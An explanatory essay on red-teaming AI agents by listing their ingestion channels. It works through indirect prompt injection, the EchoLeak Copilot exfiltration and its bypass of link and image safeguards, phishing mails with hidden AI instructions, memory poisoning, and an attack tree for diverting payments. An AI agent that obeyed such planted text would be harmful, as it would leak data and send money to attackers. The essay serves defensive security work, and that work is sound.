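# Listing what an AI agent reads as the first step of red teaming

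## How an AI agent takes in text, and how planted text can steer it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it has finished a task. Companies use agents to answer mail, write software and handle purchases. For this work, an agent has to read text that outsiders wrote, such as a supplier's invoice, a web page or a calendar invitation. Some of that text can change what the agent does next, so an attacker who can plant text where the agent will read it may be able to steer the agent without having access to it.

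Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before a hostile outsider does. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes how staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks on an agent that resisted most known ones. A red team facing a company's agent could instead begin by listing everything the agent reads and who can write to each source. It could then plant harmless text in each source and see whether the agent acts on it. Whether this is a sensible way to begin depends on how text gets into an agent.

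### The agent loop

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a mailbox, and it keeps nothing from one run to the next. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles its input, runs its tools and stores its memory. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, describes the harness of the programming agent Codex in detail. The loop runs as follows.

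1. The harness assembles the first input. In Codex this begins with a system message, descriptions of the available tools and general instructions for the model. Then come the rules on files and network access, any standing instructions from the user's configuration, a note on the working folder and, last, the user's request.
2. The model processes the whole input and produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request that the harness run a certain tool with certain arguments.
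3. If the model has produced a tool call, the harness runs the tool and appends the result to the end of the input.
4. The model processes the longer input from the beginning, and the loop goes back to step 2 until the model gives a final answer.

The input therefore keeps growing. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls for a single request, and that the next request in the same conversation includes all the earlier messages and tool calls. A web page that the agent opened in the first minute can still be in the model's input an hour later. When the input nears the maximum length the model can handle, Codex replaces it with a shorter version that represents the conversation so far. Many agents also have a longer-term memory, in which the harness saves notes from one session and adds them to the input of another.

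An ingestion channel is any route by which text or images from outside the model reach this input. A writer is any person, program or agent able to put content into a channel. The tool descriptions in step 1 are an easy channel to overlook because they look like part of the software. Codex takes some of them from separate servers that the user has connected, and Bolin mentions that these servers can change their list of tools in the middle of a conversation.

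### Labels that the model can ignore

The harness labels the parts of the input. In Codex, each item has a role, and the roles in order of priority are system, developer, user and assistant. Software then joins the items into one continuous sequence of text before the model sees them, with special markers where one role ends and the next begins. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that only these markers separate the system's instructions from a tool's output. The same parts of the model process both. Training teaches a model to give the markers weight, but its architecture doesn't force it to.

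SQL injection is a similar problem in older software. An attacker types a database command into a field meant for a name, for example, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command separately from what the user typed, so that the database never runs the user's text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models can't be fixed this way. A model doesn't separate instructions from data, and only predicts the next token (a small piece of text) from all the text so far. David C concludes that developers may never be able to rule out these attacks completely, and should limit the damage a misled model can do.

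Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that, inside four openly available models, how a text sounded outweighed the role marker around it. They wrapped passages of web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which marker surrounded a passage. Because the words were the same under every marker, the classifier could learn only from the marker's effect on that activity. They then put the users' messages from 200 real conversations inside the marker for tool output, as if the messages had come from a web page. The classifier still identified them as the user's words, with an average probability of 76 to 88 percent depending on the model.

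This misreading was correlated with successful attacks. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file through a planted command, the group of commands that registered least as user text succeeded 2 percent of the time, and the group that registered most succeeded 70 percent of the time.

Models resist many planted commands. In another test by Ye and colleagues, a plain command hidden in a web page succeeded at most 2 percent of the time against every model but one. They attribute this to memorization. Such commands appeared in the models' training, so the models recognize the pattern, but this doesn't help against unfamiliar patterns. Their internal measurements cover models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may separate the roles more clearly. But a red team cannot assume that text in a low-priority slot will carry no authority.

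### Indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In the early cases, the attacker was usually the user, who typed something that overrode the developer's instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of attacks by someone other than the user and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for them. That term now covers any steering of an agent through instructions or claims placed in content it reads, as opposed to the user's request. The definition includes claims because planted text can steer an agent without giving an order. For example, a planted notice that a supplier has changed banks can redirect a payment.

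Greshake and colleagues sorted the attacks by how the planted text reaches the system. In passive delivery, the attacker leaves the text somewhere the system is likely to search, such as a website, a social media post or a code repository, and waits for a query to retrieve it. In active delivery, the attacker sends the text to the system, for example by emailing someone whose assistant processes the inbox. An attacker can also trick users into pasting the text in. A short planted text can direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, so the source where an attack enters may contain only a small part of it.

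They tried these ideas on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, and on test applications they built on GPT-4. Bing Chat had a sidebar that could read the page open in the user's browser, and text on that page that was invisible to the user could affect its answers. The models are long out of date, but the attacker's position has hardly changed. Three years later, Hofer and colleagues still assume an attacker who controls neither the user's request nor the system message, but who can write to something the agent will fetch and relies on the agent to fetch it.

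### EchoLeak: a mail that waited

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot and named it EchoLeak. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's mailboxes, stored files, internal sites and chat history. Only employees can use it, but *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), Aim's own account, explains that anyone can email an employee and that Copilot searches those emails.

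The attack began with such a mail. It read like business correspondence meant for its human recipient, so it got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions. It stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about a subject the mail appeared to cover. Copilot then retrieved the mail along with internal material and put both into the model's input. The model followed the mail's instructions, picked out sensitive information and wrote it into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's chat window tried to load the image, the request carried the information to the attacker's server. The researchers also found a way around two further safeguards, one that removed outside links from answers and one that limited where images could come from.

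Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee never has to open the mail or follow a link. The employee still has to use Copilot, so the attacker cannot control when it reads the planted text. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the flaw, assumes a victim who at least occasionally asks for a summary or a search.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft privately, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both made it public on June 11, 2025. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 on the standard ten-point severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacker who had used it against customers, so EchoLeak is a demonstration rather than an actual theft. It is still better evidence than a test in a simulated office, because it worked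 on a live commercial product. The programmer Willison (2025), who often writes about prompt injection, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Other researchers later carried out a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it was connected to a user's Gmail. An email with hidden text made it search the inbox and send what it found to an outside address.

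Much of the ingenuity in EchoLeak went into getting the data out because, as Reddy and Gujral note, Copilot could not send mail on its own, though many other agents can.

### A purchasing assistant

In an invented example used below, a firm of 200 people runs a purchasing assistant, an agent that finds products, compares offers, places orders and handles invoices. It can send email and prepare payments, which someone on the finance team then releases. Text reaches the agent through eight channels.

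| Channel | What the assistant reads there | When it enters the input |
|---|---|---|
| User requests | Orders and questions from staff | At the start of a task |
| Incoming mail | Quotes, invoices, delivery notices | When the assistant checks or searches the mailbox |
| Calendar invitations | Titles, descriptions, attached notes | When it looks up a delivery date or a meeting |
| Shared drive | Contracts, price lists, purchasing rules | When it searches for a document |
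| Web search results | Product pages, reviews, company details | When it compares offers |
| Supplier portal | Catalogues, order status, messages | When it places or follows up an order |
| Tool descriptions | Text on what each tool does and how to call it | With every input |
| Its own memory | Notes it saved during earlier tasks | When a new task resembles an old one |

Suppose on Monday a stranger sends the firm an email that looks like a notice from its paper supplier and gives a new bank account. The assistant has no task involving that supplier, so the notice stays in the mailbox. On Thursday an office manager asks the assistant to pay the latest paper invoice. The assistant searches the mail for the supplier's name, the harness appends both the real invoice and the false notice to the input, and the model may prepare a payment to the wrong account. If it also saves the new account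 number as a note, the false number will remain after the conversation ends. Security researchers call this memory poisoning.

Attackers already send mail of roughly this sort. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on examples collected by the email security company Barracuda. One was an invoice email with hidden text for the AI system that would summarize it. The text told the system to list a change to a vendor's payment details as an urgent task in its summary, so that an employee would wire money to the attacker. On October 26, 2026, Sublime Security, another email security company, published a report on an invoice fraud campaign that aimed prompt injection at email agents. Attackers also plant text on the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes websites, found by the security company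 Zscaler, with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. These companies sell protection against such attacks, and their examples are better evidence that attackers are trying than of how often agents follow the hidden instructions.

Security researchers would begin testing the purchasing assistant in different places. Some would start with its attack surface, the openings an attacker could use, and work through the agent part by part. Chu (2026) takes this approach in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, arguing that designers cannot tell from a list of attack types where to put a defense. Others would start with the attacker's goals, because a hijacked agent that sends a harmless email is a much smaller problem than one that pays a thief. A third group would start with the model's weaknesses, because a model that mistakes a stranger's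 text for its user's will do so whether the text came from an email, a web page or its own notes.

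## Attack surface measurement: counting the ways into a system

Anyone who can inspect the purchasing assistant can list what it reads and what it can send out. These openings make up its attack surface. A red team that started with attackers instead would have to guess who they are and what they want, and if it started with flaws, it would have to guess which ones someone will find. Security engineers have tried to measure attack surfaces since the early 2000s.

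The best argument for starting with a list of openings is that it helps against flaws nobody has found yet. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, start from the fact that companies ship software with unknown flaws as well as known ones. Unlike a list of known flaws, a list of openings helps with the unknown ones, because an attacker who finds a new flaw still has to reach it through some opening. Their model leaves out a few kinds of attack, such as side channels, where the attacker learns secrets from a program's timing or power use. The owner can also close an opening without knowing what is wrong behind it. This matters a good deal for language models if David C is right that developers may never fully rule out prompt injection.

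Manadhata and Wing call their approach system-centric. It needs no assumptions about an attacker's skill or resources, so developers can use it while they are still designing the system.

### Howard's count for Windows

The idea began with Michael Howard of Microsoft, who wanted to know whether each new version of Windows was harder to attack than the last. He picked out 17 features that attackers often used and called them attack vectors. They included open sockets (points where a program listens for network connections), guest accounts, and files that anyone could change. Howard, Pincus and Wing added three more in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* to cover scripts that run in the browser and the mail program.

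Each feature had a weight, and a machine's score was the total weight of everything present on it. An open socket counted 1.0. A named pipe, which programs use to exchange data and outsiders usually can't reach over the internet, counted 0.8. An active account counted 0.7, plus 0.9 if it had administrator rights and another 0.9 if it was a guest account.

Howard and his colleagues scored seven running versions of Windows in this way, and Windows Server 2003 came out lowest. On the 20-vector count, Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server IIS scored 598.3, and Windows 2000 scored 342.2. After the team followed Microsoft's security checklists, which involved turning off services, deleting unneeded accounts and tightening file permissions, the scores fell to 395.4 and 305.1. The lower scores agreed with experience, since the Code Red worm had not affected machines set up according to the checklists.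 But the team had chosen the vectors by looking at past attacks on Windows, so agreement with past attacks is a weak test of the score.

Windows 2000 provides better evidence that making a list is useful in itself. It ran IIS by default, and Howard and colleagues report that many users hit by Code Red and a second worm, Nimda, did not know they were running a web server. One of the three researchers was among those users. They could have found out from a plain list of running services, with no weights.

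The method depended on Howard's knowledge of Windows. When Manadhata and Wing tried it on four versions of Linux, they had no definition of an attack vector, so they sorted the features they found in public notices of Linux vulnerabilities into 14 vectors. They found no systematic way to weight these, so they counted them all equally.

### Entry points, exit points, channels and data

To replace the expert's list, Manadhata and Wing wrote definitions that a developer could apply to a program's code. They model the system, its attacker, the other systems around it and a shared store of data as machines that pass data to each other. An entry point is a function of the system that receives data from this environment. It is a direct entry point if the data arrives in one of three ways:

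- A user or another system calls the function and passes it data.
- The function reads from the shared store, for example by opening a file.
- The function calls another system and gets data back.

An indirect entry point receives its data from another entry point, either direct or indirect. On a web server, the function that accepts a user's login details is a direct entry point. If it passes them to a function that checks the password, the second function is an indirect entry point. The definition is recursive, so it also covers every later function that receives the data.

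Exit points follow the same distinction for data leaving the system. A function that writes to a log file is a direct exit point, and a function that passes text to that function is an indirect one.

The model also includes channels and untrusted data items. Channels are the means of connecting to the system, such as sockets. Untrusted data items are files, cookies, database records and other stored data that both the system and the attacker can access, and that the system reads or writes directly. They need their own category because the system may read a file long after an attacker has written to it and left.

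The attack surface is then a triple of sets, (M, C, I). M stands for methods, a programmer's word for functions, and contains the entry and exit points. C contains the channels, and I contains the untrusted data items. "Channel" has a narrower meaning here than "ingestion channel" does. The assistant's mailbox is an ingestion channel, but in this model its stored mail belongs in I.

EchoLeak fits the definitions well. The attacker's mail was an untrusted data item, and the search function that retrieved it was a direct entry point. The code that displayed Copilot's answer was an exit point because it caused the employee's chat window to request the image.

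### Why a larger surface admits more attacks

Manadhata and Wing call system A's attack surface larger than system B's if A has everything in B's three sets and at least one thing more. They prove that, if the two systems are otherwise the same, every potential attack on B is also a potential attack on A, and A has at least one that B doesn't. A potential attack here is any possible sequence of actions, by the system and its environment, in which data enters or leaves the system at least once.

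The proof is short. Take the case where A has exactly one extra function, m.

1. A can do everything that B can, so every sequence that is possible with B is possible with A.
2. If m is a direct entry point, something in the environment can send it data. At least one possible sequence therefore contains m, and that sequence is impossible with B, which has no m.
3. If m is an indirect entry point, some direct entry point can pass data to it. A sequence that runs from there to m is again possible only with A. The same reasoning covers exit points.
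4. If A's extra item is a channel, some function of A needs that channel in order to run. B can never run this function, so A has an extra function after all, and steps 1 to 3 apply. The argument for an extra data item is similar.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and the definition of a potential attack is very broad. Even an office manager's request that the assistant order paper counts, because it sends data into the system. The theorem shows that adding web search to the assistant can't shrink the set of potential attacks, but not how many of the new attacks would work or how much harm they would do. It also can't rank two systems when each has an opening the other lacks, so Manadhata and Wing need weights for that comparison.

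### Damage, effort and the assumption that every opening has a flaw

The weight of an opening is the ratio of damage potential to effort. Damage potential is the harm an attacker can do by using the opening, and effort is the work of getting the access rights needed to use it.

For programs written in C, Manadhata and Wing estimate damage potential and attacker effort from properties a developer can look up. A function's damage potential depends on its privilege, because an attacker who takes over a function running as "root", the Unix account with full control of the system, gains that control. A channel's damage potential depends on its protocol, and a data item's depends on its type, since a file can carry a program while some other kinds of data can't. Effort depends on access rights for all three, and an opening that anyone can use without logging in takes the least effort.

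The measurement consists of three separate sums, one each for the ratios of everything in M, C and I. Keeping them separate avoids a problem that Howard and colleagues had acknowledged in their Windows score, where adding terms in different units "does not 'type check'". A machine with 50 surplus accounts and one with 50 surplus sockets can have the same total without being equally safe against an attack on accounts.

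Manadhata and Wing compare their sums with the usual formula for risk:

risk = the sum, over all events e, of p(e) × c(e)

Here p(e) is the probability of an event and c(e) is its consequence. For an attack surface, the event is a successful attack through one opening. The damage-to-effort ratio replaces the consequence, and p is the probability that the code behind the opening has a flaw an attacker can exploit. Nobody can estimate this probability well for undiscovered flaws, so the method sets p = 1 for every opening, which assumes that each one has such a flaw. The probabilities then drop out of the formula, leaving the three sums.

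Setting p = 1 is cautious, and it keeps the score from changing every time someone finds a flaw. But it treats an opening where attacks nearly always fail the same as one where they nearly always work. A red team testing an agent can instead use success rates from its own tests.

### Two versions of the purchasing assistant

A small calculation with invented values shows how the weights behave for the data items alone. Version 1 of the purchasing assistant reads the shared drive and incoming mail. A false bank account in either could lead to a wrong payment, so both get a damage value of 4. The drive gets an effort value of 4 because only staff can write to it, and mail gets 1 because anyone can send it. Version 2 also reads web search results. Anyone can publish a web page, but a false page would mostly spoil a comparison of offers, so its damage value is 2.

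| Data item | Damage | Effort | Ratio | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared drive | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Incoming mail | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Web search results | 2 | 1 | 2 | not read | 2 |
| Total | | | | 5 | 7 |

Suppose the firm lets its suppliers upload price lists to the drive, and the red team halves the drive's effort to 2. The drive's ratio doubles to 2, and the totals rise to 6 and 8. The gap between the versions stays the same because both read the drive. Version 2's total can't fall below version 1's with any positive weights, as long as shared items have the same weights in both.

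The order of testing changes after the firm gives suppliers access. The drive had counted for half as much as web search, and a red team short of time might have left it until last. Now the two count equally. The totals don't show this, because a rise of 1 could have come from any of the items.

### Measurements of real software

Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, measured two open-source IMAP servers (Courier and Cyrus), which give people access to their mailboxes, and two open-source FTP servers (ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD), which transfer files. To find the direct entry points, they looked for functions that call one of C's standard functions for reading data. They found the channels and data items by running each server and watching what it opened. They had no tool to trace data automatically from one function to the next, so they missed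 many indirect entry points and their totals are too low.

| Server | Entry and exit points | Channels | Data items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 522.00 | 2.25 | 72.13 |
| Cyrus | 383.60 | 3.25 | 66.50 |
| ProFTPD | 312.99 | 1.00 | 18.90 |
| Wu-FTPD | 392.33 | 1.00 | 17.60 |

Two of these totals contain small errors. Courier's published counts and weights give about 474 for entry and exit points, and ProFTPD's give 322. Correcting them does not change the rankings.

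Neither pair has a server with the smaller attack surface overall. Cyrus has the smaller surface in functions and data, while Courier has the smaller surface in channels. The researchers let the administrator decide which matters more. ProFTPD's lower score for functions fits its history, because developers who had worked on Wu-FTPD wrote it from scratch to be more secure.

The method also worked on a large commercial product. In *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Enterprise Software*, Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing built a tool that measures Java programs and tried it on three successive versions of a core component of SAP's business software. All the component's code ran with the same privilege, so they couldn't use privilege to distinguish its functions. Instead, they scored potential damage by the source of each function's data. Data from a caller scored 35, data from storage 18 and data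 from another system 1. They scored the attacker's effort as 1 for a public interface and 18 for an internal one.

The three versions scored 4,649, 4,687 and 5,298. In the third version, SAP made a public interface internal, which by itself would have lowered the score, but new features raised it by more. The report suggests that developers use the scores to decide where to focus testing, and the tool lists each function's contribution so that they can start with the largest.

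As one of several checks on the method, the researchers surveyed 20 experienced Linux administrators in the 2007 study. Nineteen agreed that functions were the right thing to measure, 19 agreed about channels and 17 about data. Fourteen agreed that the damage-to-effort ratio indicates how likely attackers are to use an opening. The administrators did not clearly agree that a channel's protocol or a data item's type indicates its damage potential. Those who disagreed said that the damage depends on the function that processes the data, and this objection applies especially strongly to agents.

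They also examined 110 Microsoft security bulletins from 2004 to 2006. Microsoft tended to rate a flaw as more severe when the affected function had high privilege, and less severe when an attacker needed more access rights to reach it. In a later check that Manadhata and Wing summarize, most of the security patches examined in open-source programs such as Firefox and ProFTPD reduced the measured attack surface.

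The most persuasive evidence is for closing openings, which can be done without scoring them. The Sasser worm used a flaw in a Windows interface that was open to everyone in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Microsoft had restricted that interface to local administrators in Windows Server 2003 to reduce the attack surface, so the worm did not affect that version. Microsoft didn't need to know about the flaw to get this protection. There is less support for the total scores. In 2007, Manadhata and colleagues said they had not yet compared their scores for particular programs with real attacks on those programs.

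### How far to trust the totals

The weights are subjective, and changing them can reverse a ranking. Manadhata and colleagues tested this on the FTP servers by changing only the numerical gap between one level and the next, keeping the privilege levels and access levels in the same order. With a gap of 2 for privilege and 17 for access, ProFTPD had the smaller attack surface, scoring 349.7 to Wu-FTPD's 444.6. With gaps of 17 and 6, ProFTPD had the larger one, scoring 1,785.3 to Wu-FTPD's 1,672.1.

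The two FTP servers have almost the same number of entry and exit points, 107 and 109, so the result depends on the weights. Courier has many more than Cyrus and had the larger score under almost every choice of weights, so the ranking was stable where a plain count would have given the same answer.

The weights also bring back the guesses that the method set out to avoid, since a team can hardly rank a system's openings without picturing an attacker, even though it can list them that way. For the SAP component, the damage values came from a threat modeling exercise in which SAP had listed possible attacks and rated their severity. *Quantifying the Attack Surface of a Web Application*, by Heumann, Keller and Türpe, offers a later measure that a red team can use on a closed product because it doesn't require the source code. It records 22 values, including whether users can upload files and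 how many cookies the site sets. Its weights are also estimates by the researchers, who say that future versions should use empirically validated ones.

Comparisons also make sense only between similar systems. Howard and colleagues warn that comparing a Windows score with a Linux score "would be a big mistake", because the relevant features and the threats differ. A red team could compare the purchasing assistant before and after an update, but comparing it with a programming agent would mean little.

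Manadhata and Wing concede a more basic problem with adding up ratios. A system with 1,000 entry points of weight 1 scores 1,000, while one with a single entry point of weight 999 scores 999, even though most people would consider the second less secure. They say similar systems have openings of comparable weight, so they don't expect such extremes in practice.

That is reasonable for two mail servers, but less so for agents. A firm could give its assistant a thousand documents that only the finance director can edit, and one mailbox that anyone can email. The documents would then make up most of the sum.

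There are ways around this. Heumann and colleagues square their 22 values, add the squares and take the square root, which gives large values more influence. In the example above, this gives about 32 for the thousand small openings and 999 for the single large one. *MATRA* (2026), a method for assessing the risks of agent systems, reports both the risk along the attacker's easiest path and the exposure across all feasible paths. A red team that only wants to know where to begin can skip the total and sort the openings by their ratios.

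### From functions to a language model

Much of the older model also applies to agents. The three ways data reaches a direct entry point cover everything the purchasing assistant reads. Staff send it requests, its harness reads stored mail and notes, and its tools call a search engine or a supplier's portal and get text back. The concept of untrusted data items also applies, almost unchanged. The false bank notice that arrives on Monday and misleads the assistant on Thursday is a lasting item that an attacker writes and the system later reads.

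*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) classifies 74 papers by how the attack reaches the agent. In 24 of them the attack arrives through tool responses, in 17 through documents the agent retrieves, and in 5 through messages from other agents. These figures reflect what researchers have chosen to study, so they are a poor guide to what attackers do.

*Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents, first identifies attack surfaces, then chooses known attack methods for each one and runs them. It defines an attack surface as an interface through which an adversary can influence the agent "under a given access assumption". The tester therefore has to decide first what access the attacker has, which Manadhata and Wing handled through the effort value.

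The idea of an indirect entry point applies poorly to agents. In an ordinary program, a developer can trace the function calls and show that text from a web page never reaches the function that makes payments. In an agent, as *PACE* (2026) notes, outside text shares a context with the model's choice of actions, so any text in the input could influence a call to any tool the model can call. The assistant has eight ingestion channels. If it can both send mail and prepare payments throughout a task, there are 16 routes from a channel to one of these two actions, and the model's architecture blocks none of them.

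*SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, notes that prompt injection often makes tool misuse possible. A list of inputs or a list of tools alone would miss part of such an attack.

The damage values therefore need rethinking. In the worked example, web search had a damage of 2 because a false page would mostly spoil a comparison of offers. But if the assistant can prepare a payment in the same task, a web page can do as much harm as an email, so web search should have a damage of 4, as mail does. This raises version 2's original total from 7 to 9. The administrators who objected that damage depends on the function processing the data had seen a version of this problem, though in an agent one model processes all the data.

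At each step of a task, *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) counts the medium- and high-risk tools visible to the agent instead of counting inputs. Like Howard, it adds a weighted version, because a plain count gives transferring money and updating a calendar entry the same weight. The harness can lower the score by hiding tools that the current step doesn't need. The score measures what a misled agent could do but not who could mislead it, so it complements a list of inputs.

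Another difficulty is deciding what counts as one item. Manadhata and colleagues counted each file twice, once for reading and once for writing. If every item has a ratio of 1, the assistant's shared drive adds 1 to the total when counted as a single item, but 500 when each of its 500 documents is counted separately. For planning tests, it makes more sense to group documents that the same people can edit and that the agent reads in the same way, and to count each group as one item.

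Agents also have openings between their own parts. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts a simple chatbot, where an attack can run only from the user's message to the answer, with a system of several agents, where attacks can also pass from memory to a model or from a model to its tools. The purchasing assistant has such a route through its notes. Suppose the harness hides the payment tool whenever the assistant searches the web. The damage from a false web page then drops back to 2 during that task. But if the assistant saves what it read as a note, the harness may include the note in the input of a later task where the payment tool is available, and the damage is 4 again.

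## Threat modeling: starting from attackers, assets and data flows

Threat modeling is a methodical review of a system's design in which engineers ask who might attack the system, what the attacker would want and how they could get it. For the purchasing assistant, engineers begin by asking which of its eight channels an attacker would use and why, since a list of the channels does not show this. Microsoft's *Chapter 3*, part of an older guide for developers, starts with assets. Developers list the valuable things the system must protect, draw its architecture and then look for threats with an attacker's goals in mind. The assets of the assistant's firm include its money, its contracts and its employees' mail.

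People who skip this step often defend the wrong thing. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) gives the example of PGP, a program that encrypts email. Its users worried about whether their keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long, but there are much easier ways to read a message than breaking either key, such as recording what the victim types. A full list of PGP's parts would include the encryption but wouldn't show that attackers had little reason to target it.

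The argument is stronger for agents, because the harm a planted text can do depends on what the agent can do next. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares two agents that read the same injected text. Little happens when the agent runs in isolation with few tools, but the text could lead an agent with broad access to files and stored passwords to leak data or change systems. If the purchasing assistant could compare offers but not send mail or prepare payments, its list of channels would be the same, but most of the danger would be gone.

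### Drawing the assistant's data flow

To follow an attack from the attacker to the asset, engineers often draw a data flow diagram. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling*, describe a version used at Microsoft with five elements:

- Interactors are the people and outside systems that supply or receive data.
- Processes are running programs.
- Data stores hold data at rest, such as files and databases.
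- Data flows are arrows that show data moving between the other elements.
- Trust boundaries are dotted lines that mark where data passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one.

In a diagram of the purchasing assistant, the model and its harness form one process, surrounded by five data stores: the mailbox, the calendar, the shared drive, the assistant's notes and the queue of prepared payments. A trust boundary encloses all six, along with the firm's staff. It excludes the suppliers, the publishers of web pages, the companies that provide the tools and anyone else who can send an email.

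Five inbound arrows cross the boundary, carrying mail, calendar invitations, search results, text from the supplier portal and tool descriptions. Outbound arrows carry sent mail, search queries and orders. A payment crosses the boundary only when someone on the finance team releases it from the queue.

One of Hernan and colleagues' rules for checking a diagram is that every data store needs a writer and a reader. In their example, the first diagram of a sales database showed nobody reading the results, because the customer had never mentioned that part. If we apply the same check to the assistant's notes, we find that the assistant is the writer, although the text may have come from a stranger's web page.

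The arrow from the mailbox to the assistant is also misleading, because it lies wholly inside the boundary but carries text from strangers, such as the false bank notice. Hernan and colleagues write that, in ordinary software, a strict theorist ignores such internal arrows because both ends are trusted, while a practitioner replies that anything can fail. Their own approach is to examine these arrows, but with less effort. For an agent the practitioner is right, since a stranger's text doesn't become trustworthy once it is in the firm's mailbox. A red team can therefore mark each store with the least trusted party who can write to it.

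### Six questions for each part

The diagram shows where data goes but not what can go wrong with it. Microsoft's engineers check for six kinds of threat, known by the acronym STRIDE. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), an internal Microsoft paper, first set them out.

| Category | Meaning | Example with the purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as another user or system | A stranger writes in a supplier's name |
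| Tampering | Changing data without permission | A false account number replaces the real one in a note |
| Repudiation | Doing something that nobody can trace or prove | The firm can't tell which mail led to a payment |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people who shouldn't see it | The assistant emails contract prices to a competitor |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | A flood of long documents stops it from finishing orders |
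| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one shouldn't have | An outsider gets a payment prepared, which only staff may request |

Some categories apply only to some elements. Hernan and colleagues check processes against all six categories. They check data stores and data flows against tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and interactors against spoofing and repudiation. The assistant's one process and five stores therefore give 6 + 15 = 21 questions, not counting those about data flows. Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* describes this method as usable by non-experts, which is plausible for a checklist.

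The old STRIDE definitions fit agents surprisingly well. Kohnfelder and Garg counted "Causing a trusted entity to modify data improperly" as tampering, and an attacker does this by using indirect prompt injection to make an agent put the wrong account number into a payment. The same attack also involves spoofing and elevation of privilege. According to Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE*, the categories overlap a great deal and aren't a rigorous classification. This matters little to a red team that uses them only to avoid missing threats.

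STRIDE is less helpful for attacks that need several parts of a system to work together. Hernan and colleagues acknowledge they can't show that parts which each resist a threat will still resist it when combined. EchoLeak depended on the combination of mailbox search and image display.

### Attack trees

Schneier's attack trees deal with combinations directly. The attacker's goal is the root of the tree. Below it are the ways to reach that goal, and below those are the smaller steps they require, down to leaves simple enough to estimate. Some nodes are alternatives (OR), and others need every step beneath them (AND). Costs pass up the tree by two rules:

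cost of an OR node = the cost of its cheapest child

cost of an AND node = the sum of the costs of its children

An OR node costs as much as its cheapest child because the attacker needs only one of them. An AND node costs the sum of its children because the attacker has to complete every one. If the nodes have yes-or-no values instead, an OR node is possible if any child is, and an AND node only if all its children are.

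Schneier uses a tree to test defenses on paper. In his example, a burglar without special equipment can open a safe most cheaply by paying a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner paid that person enough to raise the cost of a bribe to $80,000, the cheapest attack would be to threaten them, at a cost of $60,000.

### A payment to the wrong account

A red team could draw the following first draft for the goal "a payment is prepared to the wrong account". The attacker is an outsider, and the dollar figures are invented.

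- A payment is prepared to the wrong account (OR): 510
  - A false notice arrives by mail (AND): 510
    - Learn which suppliers the firm uses: 100
    - Send a mail in a supplier's name: 10
    - Word it so that the assistant believes it: 400
  - The assistant saves a false note from a web page (AND): 900
    - Learn which suppliers the firm uses: 100
    - Publish a page that the assistant will find: 200
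    - Word it so that the assistant saves the false account: 600
  - A file on the shared drive gives a false account (AND): 1,550
    - Get permission to edit files (OR): 1,500
      - Steal an employee's password: 1,500
      - Bribe an employee: 5,000
    - Change the account in a supplier's contract: 50
  - The supplier portal shows a false account (AND): 2,050
    - Break into a supplier's portal account: 2,000
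    - Change the bank details: 50

The root is an OR node, so its cost is the smallest of 510, 900, 1,550 and 2,050. The cheapest path is the false notice by mail, at 510.

Suppose the firm now blocks mail about bank details unless it really comes from a supplier's known address. The attacker then has to take over a supplier's mailbox, which costs $1,500, instead of sending a $10 mail. This raises the cost of the mail branch by $1,490, to $2,000, but raises the cost at the root by only $390, to $900, because the attacker can switch to the web page.

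The result also depends on who the attacker is. An employee who can already edit the shared drive doesn't have to pay for permission, so the drive branch falls to $50 and becomes by far the cheapest. According to O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, an extract from a book on securing servers, time may be a better measure than money for skilled attackers who do the work themselves.

The wording costs are the hardest to estimate because they depend on how easily an attacker can mislead the model. In the original tree, mail remains the cheapest path if its wording costs less than $790 and the other figures stay the same. The team can start with a rough estimate and correct it after testing.

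### Published lists of threats to agents

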